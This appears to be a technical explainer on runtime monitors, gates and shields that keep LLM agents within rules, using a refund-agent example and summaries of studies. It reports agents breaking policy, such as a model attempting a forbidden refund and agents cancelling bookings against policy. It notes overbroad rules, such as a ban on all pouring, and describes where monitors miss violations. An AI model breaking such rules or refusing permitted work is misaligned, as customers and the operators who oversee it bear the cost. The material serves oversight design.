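# Runtime monitors that act before AI agents break rules, and what they cost in task success

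## Agents, rules over time and the monitors that check them

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It reads a request, calls a program such as a database search or a payment service, reads the result, and repeats this until it finishes the task or gives up. Businesses that use agents set rules for the work, and a runtime monitor is a separate program that checks the agent's actions against those rules while the agent runs. The simplest monitors report a breach after it has happened. More advanced ones estimate whether a breach is coming and try to prevent it by warning the agent, making it choose again, replacing its action or stopping the run. Some of these interruptions affect agents that would not have broken a rule, and a task that would have succeeded may then fail.

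The basic technique, runtime verification, is older than language models. In *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart contrast it with model checking, which examines every possible execution of a system and therefore needs a precise description of it. Runtime verification checks only the executions that occur, so it works even when the system's internals can't be inspected, as is usually the case for a company that rents a language model from a provider.

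### The agent as a black box

Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, whose monitoring system TRAC is one of the main attempts to forecast and prevent breaches, describe the agent as a function M. At step t it receives an input iₜ and returns an output oₜ:

oₜ = M(i₁, o₁, i₂, o₂, …, iₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁, iₜ)

The list in brackets is the history, which contains everything the agent has received and produced so far, plus the newest input. An input may be empty, as when an agent takes several actions in a row without a reply. The monitor can read the history and the new output, but not the model's weights or internal calculations. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that commercial providers do not even expose the probabilities of all the possible next words.

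A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same history can lead to different actions. This notation makes M look deterministic, but oₜ is better seen as one of several draws the agent might have made.

An agent's output changes nothing until other software carries it out. When the agent writes a refund request, for example, a program has to pass that request to the payment service, and a monitor can check the request before that happens. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) describes ContrAgent, a system that checks each proposed tool call at this point and allows or rejects it. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) separates monitors that only receive a report of an event from those for which the surrounding software holds the operation until the monitor has answered. A monitor of the first kind may detect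 a forbidden refund and still be unable to stop it.

### Two rules for a refund agent

Take a customer-service agent for an online shop. It can look up orders, confirm who the customer is, accept returns, issue refunds and write messages. The shop gives it two rules:

- Rule 1: the agent must not issue a refund before it has confirmed the customer's identity.
- Rule 2: once the agent has accepted a return, it must issue the refund within five steps.

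Rules like the first are common. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of the field by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), uses authentication before data access as its standard example of an ordering rule. The retail part of τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, requires the agent to establish the user's identity before doing anything else. In one τ-bench case that Kamath and colleagues report, a customer asked to return a digital camera and supplied an order number. The agent fetched the order and disclosed its details without checking who was asking, even though a second language model was acting as its guardrail. In another, a customer pressed for a refund to a PayPal account for a credit card purchase. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the payment, even though its instructions prohibited it. Without any guardrail, that model scored 77.4% for conformance to the benchmark's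 policies, and GPT-5 scored 83.7%.

Rule 1 is a prohibition. A single action breaks it, and an investigator can identify that action afterwards. Rule 2 is an obligation with a deadline, which the agent breaks by doing five other things instead, each of them possibly harmless or even helpful. The TextWorld cooking game in Alamdari and colleagues' experiments has a published rule of the same kind: the agent may take the knife only if it will chop, slice or dice something with it within the next four steps.

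Under Rule 2 the agent has five steps to refund an accepted return, so a breach happens at a definite moment. If the rule required only that the agent refund the return eventually, no unfinished run could break it, since the refund might still come. Xiao and colleagues need a separate check at the end of the session to catch open-ended obligations like this.

The definition of a step also matters. Xiao and colleagues count only agent actions, so a tool's reply does not count toward the five. Ferrando warns that a monitor counts only the events that reach it. If an engineer filters out diagnostic messages to save time, a limit of six events spans a longer period than before, and an approval from long ago looks recent. For the refund agent, a step is one action, either a tool call or a message to the customer.

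### Writing the rules in temporal logic

English is loose about time, so most work on such rules uses linear temporal logic, a notation that adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". Its building blocks are plain facts that are true or false at each step. Four operators are enough here:

- next f: f holds at the following step (symbol ○).
- always f: f holds now and at every later step (□).
- eventually f: f holds now or at some later step (◇).
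- f until g: g holds at some point, now or later, and f holds at every step before that (U).

The refund agent needs three facts: *confirmed* (the identity check succeeded at this step), *accepted* (the agent accepted a return) and *refunded* (a refund went through). Rule 1 is then nearly

(not refunded) until confirmed

which has the same form as an example in Bauer and colleagues, where nothing bad may happen before a program calls its initialising function. It is only nearly right because "until" also requires the second fact to arrive. A customer who asks about opening hours and leaves never has an identity check, and the formula would fault that conversation although no money moved. The repaired rule is

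((not refunded) until confirmed) or always (not refunded)

Such mistakes are easy to make, and language models make them often. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 24.8% to 34.2% of the models' translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

Rule 2 takes a little more machinery. Let D₁ stand for "refunded", and let Dₙ stand for "refunded, or next Dₙ₋₁". So D₅ means that a refund happens now or within the four steps after this one. Rule 2 becomes

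always (accepted → next D₅)

where the arrow means "if … then". The "next" starts the count on the step after the acceptance, which gives the agent its full five steps.

### Labels, verdicts and what remains of a rule

This logic cannot interpret a conversation directly, so a labeller turns the history into facts. The labeller may be a pattern match on a tool's name, a trained classifier or another language model. Alamdari and colleagues let it read the whole history because one message often shows only part of what is going on. For *confirmed*, the agent's own statement that it has checked the customer is not evidence. Kamath and colleagues require a successful result from the user-lookup tool and a match between that user and the order's owner. An attempted refund should not count as *refunded*. Ferrando shows that if it does, a monitor enforcing Rule 1 blocks a premature refund, records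 the attempt as a permanent breach, and then rejects every later refund, including the proper ones. Under Rule 2, an attempt that the payment service declined would wrongly count as meeting the obligation to the customer.

Given the labels so far, a rule has one of three verdicts, which Alamdari and colleagues adopt from earlier work by Bauer and colleagues. The verdict is *violated* if every possible continuation of the run breaks the rule, *satisfied* if every continuation keeps it, and *undecided* otherwise. Rule 1 is permanently *satisfied* once an identity check succeeds. Rule 2 cannot be *satisfied* mid-run, because the customer may always return something else.

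TRAC computes its verdicts by formula progression. Bacchus and Kabanza (2000) developed the version it uses for automated planning, to discard a half-built plan as soon as it could no longer lead to a good one. After each step the procedure rewrites the rule into whatever the rest of the run still has to satisfy:

- A plain fact becomes true or false, according to the labels.
- "Next f" becomes f.
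- "Always f" becomes the rewritten f, together with "always f" again.
- "And", "or" and "not" stay in place while the procedure rewrites their parts.

Ordinary simplification then reduces "false or f" to f. Bacchus and Kabanza proved that the old formula holds at one step exactly when the rewritten formula holds at the next.

Suppose the agent accepts a return at step 3. Rule 2 says "always (not accepted, or next D₅)", which is the same formula with the arrow spelled out. *Accepted* is true, so "not accepted" becomes false, "next D₅" becomes D₅, and the bracket reduces to D₅. The "always" puts the original rule back beside it, in case of further returns. What remains is "D₅ and Rule 2". At step 4 the agent does something else. D₅ means "refunded, or next D₄", and with no refund this becomes "false or D₄", which is D₄. The count then runs down:

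| Step | Action | Labels | What remains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up the order | none | Rule 2 | undecided |
| 2 | confirms the identity | confirmed | Rule 2 | undecided |
| 3 | accepts the return | accepted | D₅ and Rule 2 | undecided |
| 4 | asks what was wrong with the item | none | D₄ and Rule 2 | undecided |
| 5 | answers a question about delivery | none | D₃ and Rule 2 | undecided |
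| 6 | looks up a second order | none | D₂ and Rule 2 | undecided |
| 7 | suggests a replacement | none | D₁ and Rule 2 | undecided |
| 8 | says goodbye | none | false | violated |

A refund at step 6 would have turned D₃ into true and left only Rule 2, with no required action outstanding. The verdict is the same after step 7 as after step 1, although by step 7 only one action can prevent a violation. The remaining formula shows this difference. It is short enough to put into words, which TRAC can add to the agent's prompt as a reminder.

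If the conversation ends after step 5, the three verdicts leave Rule 2 permanently undecided, because they are defined for runs that continue. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts instead, splitting "undecided" according to whether the rule would be satisfied or violated if the run ended now. After step 5, Rule 2 is "currently violated", and the monitor can treat that verdict as final when the customer hangs up.

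Progression can also be late to detect a violation. Suppose the shop adds a third rule, that a fraud warning bars all further refunds, and a warning arrives at step 4, just after the agent has accepted the return. The agent must then issue a refund by step 8 but must never issue one, so it cannot avoid breaking a rule. Yet the remaining formula, "D₄ and always (not refunded)" plus the standing rules, does not simplify to false, and the verdict stays undecided for up to four more steps. Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this gap and cite an argument that such cases seldom occur in real specifications. That may be right for single rules, but it seems optimistic where several rules can conflict. Winkler and colleagues test after every step whether any continuation could satisfy what remains, which detects the conflict at step 4. Their method handled 18% more of their test problems than the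 standard one, which compiles the rule into a state machine beforehand, though the state machine was about twice as fast on problems that both could handle.

### Why not ask a language model to judge the log?

Alamdari and colleagues compared TRAC, which uses a language model to label each step and progression to reason about time, with the simpler method of giving a language model the log and the rules and asking it for the violations. They tested both in three text environments: a truck-delivery planning problem, the cooking game and a simulated science laboratory. Some of the judging models got only the log and the rules in English, some also got worked examples, and some got the correct labels for every step as well. TRAC scored highest throughout, and with small labelling models it matched or beat the largest models judging alone. The correct labels did not reliably help the judging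 models, which suggests that they could recognise the events but made mistakes about their order and timing. However, the answer key came from TRAC's own procedure with perfect labels, so TRAC shared its conventions about when to count a breach, and the judging models may not have.

A second experiment avoids that problem. The researchers generated random logs with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and asked models whether a whole log satisfied a rule of the form "eventually A, and at some later step B". They increased the distance between A and B from 1 step to 1,000. Smaller models started to lose accuracy at a distance of about 10 and fell to nearly the level of guessing, while frontier models stayed accurate. With a more complex rule, a tree of alternative event sequences, the frontier models also became less accurate. Accuracy also fell as the number of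 rules rose from 1 to 20, and as each step described more objects.

The models the researchers tested, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are well behind the best models of late 2026 and had no tools, so the exact gaps have probably changed. An agent that can run code could write the check itself, but it would then be doing what TRAC does. The case for the split holds even if models improve, because with correct labels, progression makes no mistakes on rules like these and needs no model call for the temporal reasoning.

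The split moves the errors into the labels. Labelling accuracy was 98% to 99% in the science laboratory and about the same in the cooking game, except for the smallest model, which scored 87%. In the truck problem it was between 77% and 79% for all six models, large and small. Alamdari and colleagues call language models highly effective labellers, which is hard to reconcile with the truck problem, where roughly one label in five was wrong.

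### Four jobs

Labels and rules can serve four purposes, and people use the word "monitor" for all of them. Auditing means giving the verdict at each step of a finished log. An audit of last month's conversations will find the run in the table, but only after the customer has gone without the refund. Detecting means computing the same verdict while the agent works, so the alarm sounds at step 8.

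A forecast is useful while the verdict is still undecided, so forecasting needs a different kind of monitor. Alamdari and colleagues define a predictive monitor as one that takes the history and returns the probability that a given pattern of verdicts, such as one containing a violation, will appear now or within the next k steps, where k is the horizon. After step 6 in the table, a monitor with a horizon of one step correctly puts the risk at zero, since the deadline falls at step 8. With a horizon of two, it has to estimate how likely the agent is to spend both remaining actions on something other than what the rule requires. TRAC makes such estimates by sampling possible next actions from the agent.

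Alamdari and colleagues define an intervening monitor as one that may change the agent's next input, its proposed output or both, provided that the predicted probability of a violation does not rise. For the refund agent, the monitor could add a reminder after step 6 that a refund is due, or make a refund call in place of the suggested replacement at step 7. The condition covers only the predicted risk of breaking a rule, so a monitor that made the agent refuse every return would meet it for Rule 2, even though no customer would get a refund.

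## When blocking the next action is enough, and when it is too late

How early an intervening monitor has to act depends on the rule. Under Rule 1, the shop's monitor can wait until the refund agent proposes a refund without an identity check, then block the refund. Under Rule 2, if the monitor waits that long, blocking the next action may no longer help.

A gate allows or rejects the proposed next action based on the history, without predicting later steps. In terms of formula progression, it rewrites the rule as though the agent had already taken that action, and rejects the action if the rewritten rule is false.

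Preempting a violation means intervening against an action that breaks no rule itself, because of what would follow it. A gate would let that action pass, since the verdict would still be undecided afterwards and a gate acts only when the violation is the next event. Preemption acts earlier, so it needs some knowledge of the steps between the action and the violation, either a forecast of the agent's behaviour or a model of what the agent can still do.

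### Where a gate is enough

Suppose the refund agent proposes a refund at step 4 and the history contains no successful identity check. The gate rejects the call and no money moves. The agent can then check the identity and try again, or end the conversation without a refund, which also satisfies Rule 1. A gate is enough here because the refund itself would break the rule, and blocking it always leaves the agent within the rule.

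*VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that enforces many rules of this shape for agents that follow written skill documents. One of them allows a handoff only if valid output has appeared earlier in the run. The formula uses an operator that refers to the past, "at some point so far", and Rule 1 in the same style is

always (refunded → at some point so far, confirmed)

This version needs no repair for the customer who only asks about opening hours, since it requires nothing of a run without a refund.

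A gate needs to know what the agent has already done. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe an agent that reads a confidential file, writes a summary and emails it to an outsider. A check of each step in isolation would approve all three. They conclude that step-by-step checks can't detect such leaks, but this is true only of checks without memory. A gate that records which files the agent has read can reject the email.

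### Writing a gate in AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, introduced a small language for writing gates. Each rule has a trigger, a list of predicates and one or more enforcements. The trigger is an event: the agent is about to act, the state of its surroundings has changed, or the agent is about to finish. The predicates are yes-or-no tests, written as ordinary program code, on the user's request and the run so far. If all of them are true, the software carries out the enforcement. It may stop the run, ask the user for permission, take a prescribed action, or tell the language model which rule it was about to break and have it choose again. Rule 1 could look like this, with the exclamation mark for "not":

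```
rule @identity_before_refund
trigger issue_refund
check !identity_confirmed
enforce llm_self_examine
end
```

In the researchers' tests, evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while a whole run took 10 to 25 seconds. But asking the model to reconsider requires another model call.

Wang and colleagues tried the system on a simulated household robot that received dangerous instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. Without rules, the robot carried out as many as 79% of the instructions in one hazard category. With rules, it carried out none in any category, but its success on harmless tasks fell from 58.62% to 54.26%. The researchers wrote the rules by hand from descriptions of the risks, so the zero rate is less impressive than it looks, and the loss on harmless tasks is more informative.

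Much of that loss in task success depends on how precisely someone writes the predicates. One rule lets the robot pour liquid only onto a list of objects that may get wet, and it alone covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios. When the researchers had OpenAI's o1 model write rules instead, it turned a vague instruction about pouring into a ban on all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a houseplant.

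*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate against attacks on agents that scans the arguments of each tool call for known attack patterns and holds risky calls for a human to approve. It blocked all 48 attacks in the researchers' own test set but also flagged 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were database queries containing an "or" condition, which resembles a common attack. The gate has no effect on calls that reach a tool by another route.

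### Gates that raised task success

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a setting where gates improved task success as well as compliance. They used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which an agent changes and cancels bookings for a simulated customer. The airline's policy appears only in the agent's instructions, and the tools carry out any well-formed request. If the agent cancels a ticket that the policy doesn't allow it to cancel, the cancellation goes through without an error. The researchers mainly tested GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model. In 78% of its failures, the run left the database in the wrong state with no tool error.

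Each of their gates is a function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current database, and returns "allow" or "reject". It makes no model call and changes nothing. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason in place of the tool's result and can plan again. If the gate's code crashes, the agent's tool call goes through.

The main experiment used four gates. They rejected cancellations ruled out by the fare, timing, insurance or flown segments; baggage changes that broke the allowance rules; any change in the number of passengers; and any write to a record the agent had not read. The researchers ran each of 50 tasks five times with and without the gates, then repeated the experiment with 15 new runs per task.

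| Measure | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|
| Success, all 50 tasks | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| Success, repeat experiment | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| Success on the 26 tasks where a gate fired | 13.8% | 33.1% |
| Success on the 24 tasks where none fired | 46.7% | 51.7% |
| Success in all five runs of a task | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| Success of GPT-5.2, all 50 tasks | 61.2% | 71.6% |

Blocking an action can raise success because the benchmark scores the final database. A forbidden cancellation leaves the database wrong, so the run has usually failed by the time anyone could notice. Rejecting the call before it runs gives the agent another chance. If a benchmark gave credit for forbidden shortcuts, the same gates would probably lower the score.

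Most of the gain came from tasks where a gate fired, and the difference on the other tasks could be due to chance. The gates helped most when the customer lied. In one task, the customer gives a false time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, and agents without them in at most 1 of 16, because the gate used the facts in the database rather than the customer's story. A clearer prompt would not have helped, since the agent already had the rule but was wrong about the facts.

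In another task, the gate kept rejecting forbidden calls, but the agent never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs. The baggage gate made 42 rejections, 40 of which blocked calls that belong to the correct solution. The cancellation gate made 161 rejections, all of them right, and Reddy and colleagues credit it with almost the whole gain.

Their evidence for this is mixed. When they removed the cancellation gate from a larger set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points. Removing any one of the other four raised success by 3 to 6 points, including the passenger gate, whose nine rejections were all correct. Either correct blocks can still lower task success, or differences of this size are noise.

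Gates also added little where the tools already enforced the policy. On eight retail tasks from the same benchmark, whose tools return an error for forbidden requests, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8% with a gate. The difference is within chance, and the researchers trace most of it to a bug that blocked corrected retries. On BFCL, a test of whether models call functions correctly, their gate never fired in 200 cases.

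The airline result is solid for the small model and weaker for GPT-5.2, where the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points and nobody has repeated the experiment. GPT-5.2 still attempted forbidden writes, with a gate firing in 43 of its 250 runs. The researchers wrote the gates from the airline's policy and tested them on the same 50 tasks. They did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would work as well. They also could not separate the effect of the block from the effect of the explanation that comes with it, which may be what helps the agent recover.

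### A return that cannot end well

Suppose a customer wants to return a coat she ordered with an email address she can no longer access. The shop confirms a customer's identity by sending a code to the email address on the order. The only alternative is a staff check, which takes until the next day. The agent sends the code at step 2, but the customer cannot read it. At step 3 the agent accepts the return anyway, leaving the identity check for later.

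Rule 2 now requires a refund by step 8, but Rule 1 forbids one until the shop has confirmed who she is. The agent breaks Rule 1 if it pays and Rule 2 if it does anything else through step 8. Halting the run also breaks Rule 2, because the refund is never paid.

| Step | Action | Gate | Can the agent still keep both rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | looks up the order | allows | yes |
| 2 | sends a code, which the customer cannot read | allows | yes |
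| 3 | accepts the return | allows | no |
| 4 to 7 | talks to the customer | allows | no |
| 8 | issues the refund | rejects, under Rule 1 | no |
| 8 | does anything else | rejects, under Rule 2 | no |

The gate lets the agent accept the return because doing so breaks neither rule. It first rejects an action at step 8, when it has to reject every action. The last safe moment is before step 3, when the agent can still decline the return or ask the customer to come back after the staff check.

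The method of Winkler and colleagues, which tests whether any continuation could satisfy the remaining formula, would not find this dead end either. The formulas still allow the identity check to succeed at step 5. The shop's procedure for confirming identities rules that out, but it is not part of the two rules. A monitor therefore needs some model of the agent's surroundings as well as the rules.

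An engineer who foresees the problem can add a gate that blocks every acceptance until the shop has confirmed the customer's identity. This removes the dead end, but it also delays customers who would have read out the code at step 5 without trouble. A person can work this out by hand for two rules and one trap, but is likely to miss a case when dozens of rules interact.

### Shields and the safe set

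Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error, found a way to calculate where such traps are. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes how to build a gate, called a shield, from the rules and a rough model of the environment before the agent starts. The calculation treats the problem as a game in which the environment may make any move the model permits. It finds every state from which the agent can keep the rules whatever the environment does, and the shield rejects any action that could lead out of those states.

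One of their examples is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. While the valve is open, up to 2 litres flow in each second, and the outflow may be zero. To limit wear, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds once opened, so opening it commits the controller to adding up to 6 litres. That could bring the level from 93 litres to 99, but from 94 it could reach 100 and break the rule. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve above 93 litres, even though opening it does not itself break the rule. Accepting a return is a similar commitment, because a refund is then due.

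Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks no more than it must, given the model of the environment. A vague model allows the environment more bad moves, so the shield is stricter. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the technique. Its software computes the shield once, before training, and its experiments compare shields with different risk thresholds.

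Control engineers face the same problem in physical systems such as aircraft and robots. An action can appear to violate nothing and still steer the system to a state where failure is unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this as the fundamental problem of their field. Engineers use the term "safe set" for the states from which the system can still avoid every violation. In the coat example, the agent leaves the safe set at step 3 and breaks a rule at step 8.

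### The safety value

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, apply the safe set to language model agents. They begin with a margin, ℓ(s), which measures how far a state s of the world is from failure and is negative once failure has happened. For a car it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent it is the budget minus the total in the cart. The agent has no direct access to s, so the method works from z, an encoding of the agent's recent observations and actions. The safety value of z is

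V(z) = max over policies π of [ min over times t ≥ 0 of ℓ(sₜ) ]

A policy is a way of choosing actions. The inner part is the smallest margin that ever occurs under a given policy, and the outer part takes the largest of these values across all policies. V is therefore the best worst-case margin that any policy can achieve. If V is zero or more, the agent is inside the safe set. If V is negative, every policy ends in failure.

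In one of their shopping runs, the safety value turned negative well before the failure. The agent had a $50 budget and a cart of seven items costing $469.89, and it could remove only five items before checkout. Since the total counts only at checkout, the safety value here is $50 minus the lowest total the agent can still reach. An unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, removed items in the order below. The last two columns are calculated from the prices of the items left.

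| Removal | Price of item | Cart total | Lowest total still reachable | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | $469.89 | $31.46 | +$18.54 |
| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 | +$18.54 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 | +$18.54 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 | −$0.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 | −$68.98 |

The third removal lowers the total, but it uses one of the five removals on the cheapest item in the cart. Even the best use of the two remaining removals leaves the cart 99 cents over budget.

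### Monitor, fallback and switching rule

The value of a situation also gives a value for each action. Q(z, a) is the safety value if the agent takes action a now and behaves as safely as possible afterwards. Pandya and colleagues build a safety filter on it, with the three parts that such filters have in control engineering:

- The monitor computes Q for the agent's proposed action.
- The fallback policy chooses the action with the highest Q.
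- The switching rule lets the agent's action through if its Q is above zero, and otherwise puts the fallback action in its place.

In the shopping run, an exact filter would have allowed the first two removals and replaced the third. For the customer with the coat, it would have replaced the acceptance at step 3, perhaps with a message asking her to come back after the staff check.

Such a filter leaves the agent alone until the last moment when the fallback still works. This keeps interference low but leaves no room for error in estimating when that moment is. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and vehicles, lists what safe switching requires in practice: a justified estimate of where recovery is possible, enough time for sensing and switching, and rules for returning control without constant back and forth. For a refund agent, delay is a minor problem compared with a labeller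 that is wrong about whether the shop has confirmed the identity.

### Teaching a small language model the safety value

Nobody can calculate Q exactly for an agent that reads web pages, so Pandya and colleagues train a model to approximate it. They start from Llama 3.2 1B, which is smaller still than the shopping agent above, and use reinforcement learning in a simulator. A language model gives a score to every token, or word fragment, that could come next. Training turns these scores into estimates of Q, while the simulator supplies the true margin after each step. Each update moves the estimate for an action toward

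(1 − γ) ℓ(s′) + γ min{ ℓ(s′), max over a′ of Q(z′, a′) }

where s′ and z′ are the state and its encoding after the action, a′ is a possible next action, and γ is 0.99. The "min" takes the lower of two numbers, the margin right after the action and the best value attainable from there. A crash several steps ahead therefore gradually lowers the estimates for the actions that made it unavoidable. It does not lower them for earlier actions from which the car could still have turned away. The term with the small weight 1 − γ is there so that repeated updates settle on an answer.

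In the driving tasks, the researchers extend the formula to also reward reaching the end of the track. Training took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics card, depending on the task. The finished guardrail needs only the scene description and the proposed action, so it can protect different agents without access to their weights.

Training the filter requires a simulator that produces the actual result of each action, and the rules are fixed once training starts. Pandya and colleagues name both as limitations and offer no formal guarantee that the learned filter is right. A shop that wanted such a filter would have to simulate its customers. It would also need a numerical measure of how close a conversation is to breaking Rule 2, which is harder to define than the distance to an obstacle.

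### What the learned filter achieved

In the main test, a simple driving simulation, a car moves at constant speed along a track with two round obstacles. At each step the agent reads a description of the scene and steers left, right or straight ahead. When the guardrail did all the driving, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A version with direct access to the simulator's true state reached the goal in 85.2%, so working from text lowered the success rate by only 7.9 percentage points. GPT-5, without training for the task, reached the goal in 39.5% of runs, but the researchers had set its reasoning to the minimum, so that figure is a poor guide to what current models could do.

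They then used the guardrail to protect three Llama agents, and compared it with a flag-and-block guardrail modelled on Meta's Llama Guard. This second guardrail was trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash, and stopped the run if so. It had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping the simulation does not count as a crash. A real car at speed cannot simply stop like this. Agents with the flag-and-block guardrail succeeded no more often than unprotected ones, whereas the guardrail with a fallback policy had the highest success rate with all three agents.

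Another comparison shows that timing made much of the difference. The researchers paired the flag-and-block alarm with a recovery policy that drives well, reaching the goal in 81.9% of runs when it controls every step, but success did not substantially improve. The alarm sounded only when the next action would cause a collision, and by then even this policy often could not avoid one.

The learned monitor errs in the other direction, overestimating how often its fallback policy can recover. It correctly identified 99% of the actions from which the fallback recovered, but only 56% of those from which it did not. It judged the other 44% safe.

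The shopping and driver-assistance results are weaker evidence, and neither test included a flag-and-block guardrail. In the shopping test, the guardrail kept 7 of 8 carts within budget, as did GPT-4o with no special training. Untrained Llama models kept 4 or 5 within budget. Eight carts are too few to rank these systems.

In the driver-assistance test, a language model played a human driver and the guardrail could only give verbal advice. The guardrail received the correct steering direction, so the test mostly measured whether it could persuade the driver. Advice raised the driver's success from 44.9% to 64.2% and cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a stubborn driver, who listened only to advice that sounded urgent, success rose from 26.4% to 41.6%. The guardrail intervened at 62% of steps with the ordinary driver and 72% with the stubborn one, so it was guiding most of the drive rather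 than stepping in occasionally. In a variant with advice at every step, the ordinary driver reached the goal in 82.4% of runs with an untrained Llama 3.2 1B as the guardrail, and training raised this only to 84.9%.

### Will it happen, and can it still be avoided?

TRAC, the system of Alamdari and colleagues, estimates whether the agent will break the rule if it carries on, whereas the safety value concerns whether anyone can still avoid the violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori use the term "point of no return" for a state from which an agent, left alone, has more than an 85% chance of a violation within five steps. Reading credentials puts an agent at what they call elevated risk. Using a Markov model fitted to past runs, they estimate the chance of a violation within five steps from that level at 96.9% in their communication tasks. But the agent has to send a message to leak the credentials,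 and a gate could still reject it. The violation is very likely if nobody intervenes but easy to avoid, so by the standard of the safe set the agent can still turn back.

The refund shop has states of several kinds:

| State | Will the agent break a rule if it carries on? | Can it still keep both rules? | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity confirmed, return accepted at step 3, agent still chatting after step 7 | very likely | yes, by refunding at step 8 | replace the next action with the refund |
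| Customer with the coat, agent about to accept the return | yes, at step 8 | yes, by not accepting | block the acceptance |
| Customer with the coat, return accepted | yes | no | limit the harm and call a person |
| Return accepted, identity check pending, nearly every customer passes | unlikely | probably, but the customer may fail the check | speed up the check |

When only the refund is missing, the monitor can wait, because the agent may still issue the refund itself at step 6 or 7, which would make an earlier intervention a false alarm. Waiting is safe only if the fallback is reliable, so if a shop's payment service sometimes fails, the monitor should intervene a step or two sooner.

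For the customer with the coat, waiting to intervene is a mistake. After step 2, a forecast has to reach six steps ahead to include the breach at step 8. If a gate already enforces Rule 1, a predictive monitor with a five-step horizon correctly reports no risk within that horizon, and the agent accepts the return. An alarm at step 4 would have a warning time of four steps but would not prevent the breach. The alarm has to come before the agent leaves the safe set, and a long warning time does not ensure that.

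Once the agent has accepted the coat, the monitor can only influence which rule the agent breaks. Paying an unidentified person may lose the money for good, while paying a day late, after the staff check, is mostly an annoyance. The two rules don't rank these outcomes, so the shop has to decide in advance which breach it prefers.

While the identity check was pending, a shield built on the worst case would have blocked the acceptance, because some customers fail the check. A forecast would have put the risk at a few percent and allowed the acceptance. The forecast is probably the better guide if a breach would mean a late payment, but if it would mean a large fraud, the shop may prefer to make everyone wait for the code.

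## Measuring violations prevented and task success lost

A shop's choice between making every customer wait for a code and accepting an occasional fraud depends on how many violations each monitor prevents and how many tasks it causes to fail. A monitor's log doesn't contain either number. It records interventions, but doesn't show which ones stopped a violation, which stopped nothing, and which ruined a task that was going well.

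### Four outcomes for every run

A run either completes its task or doesn't, and it either keeps the rules or breaks one. For the refund agent, the four combinations look like this:

| | Keeps the rules | Breaks a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the task | confirms the identity and pays the refund on time | pays the right refund without checking the identity |
| Does not complete the task | turns away a customer with a valid return | accepts the return and never pays |

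τ-bench scores the final state of the database, so an agent that rightly refuses a refund completes its task even though it didn't do what the customer asked.

The violation rate is the share of runs in the right-hand column, and the task success rate is the share in the top row. Compliant success is the share in the top left cell. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024), in *ST-WebAgentBench*, call this completion under policy (CuP) and define it as

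CuP = (1/T) × Σₜ Cₜ × Kₜ

where T is the number of tasks, Cₜ is 1 if the agent completed task t, and Kₜ is 1 if it broke no policy along the way. Both are otherwise 0. Their benchmark has 375 tasks in business web applications, with 3,057 policies attached. Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3% of the tasks on average, but their CuP was only 15.0%, so more than a third of the completed tasks involved a violation.

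*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) calls this measure the safe success rate, and *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) calls it conformance-gated success. Dantas and colleagues treat the safe success rate as the primary measure of whether enforcement works.

Scores from different papers are still hard to compare. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) uses the CuP formula on two benchmarks, but it checks compliance with a language model on one and with fixed rules on the other. CuP also depends on how many policies apply to a task. In Levy and colleagues' tests, it fell from 18.2% on tasks with one policy to 7.1% on tasks with five or more, while raw completion hardly changed. They also counted a task as completed if any of three attempts succeeded, which overstates how well an agent would serve a shop's customer, who gets one attempt. Their best agent had a CuP of 20% by that count,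 but only 5% when all three attempts had to succeed and comply.

Task success, compliant success and the violation rate together determine how many runs fall into each of the four combinations of task outcome and compliance. He et al. report that GPT-5.4-mini, without a guardrail, completed 48% of 50 airline tasks, completed 34% without a violation, and kept the rules in 64% of runs. That makes 17 compliant successes, 7 successes with a violation, 15 compliant failures and 11 failures with a violation. Because 11 of the 18 runs with violations also failed the task, the gap between 48% and 34% understates how often the agent broke the rules.

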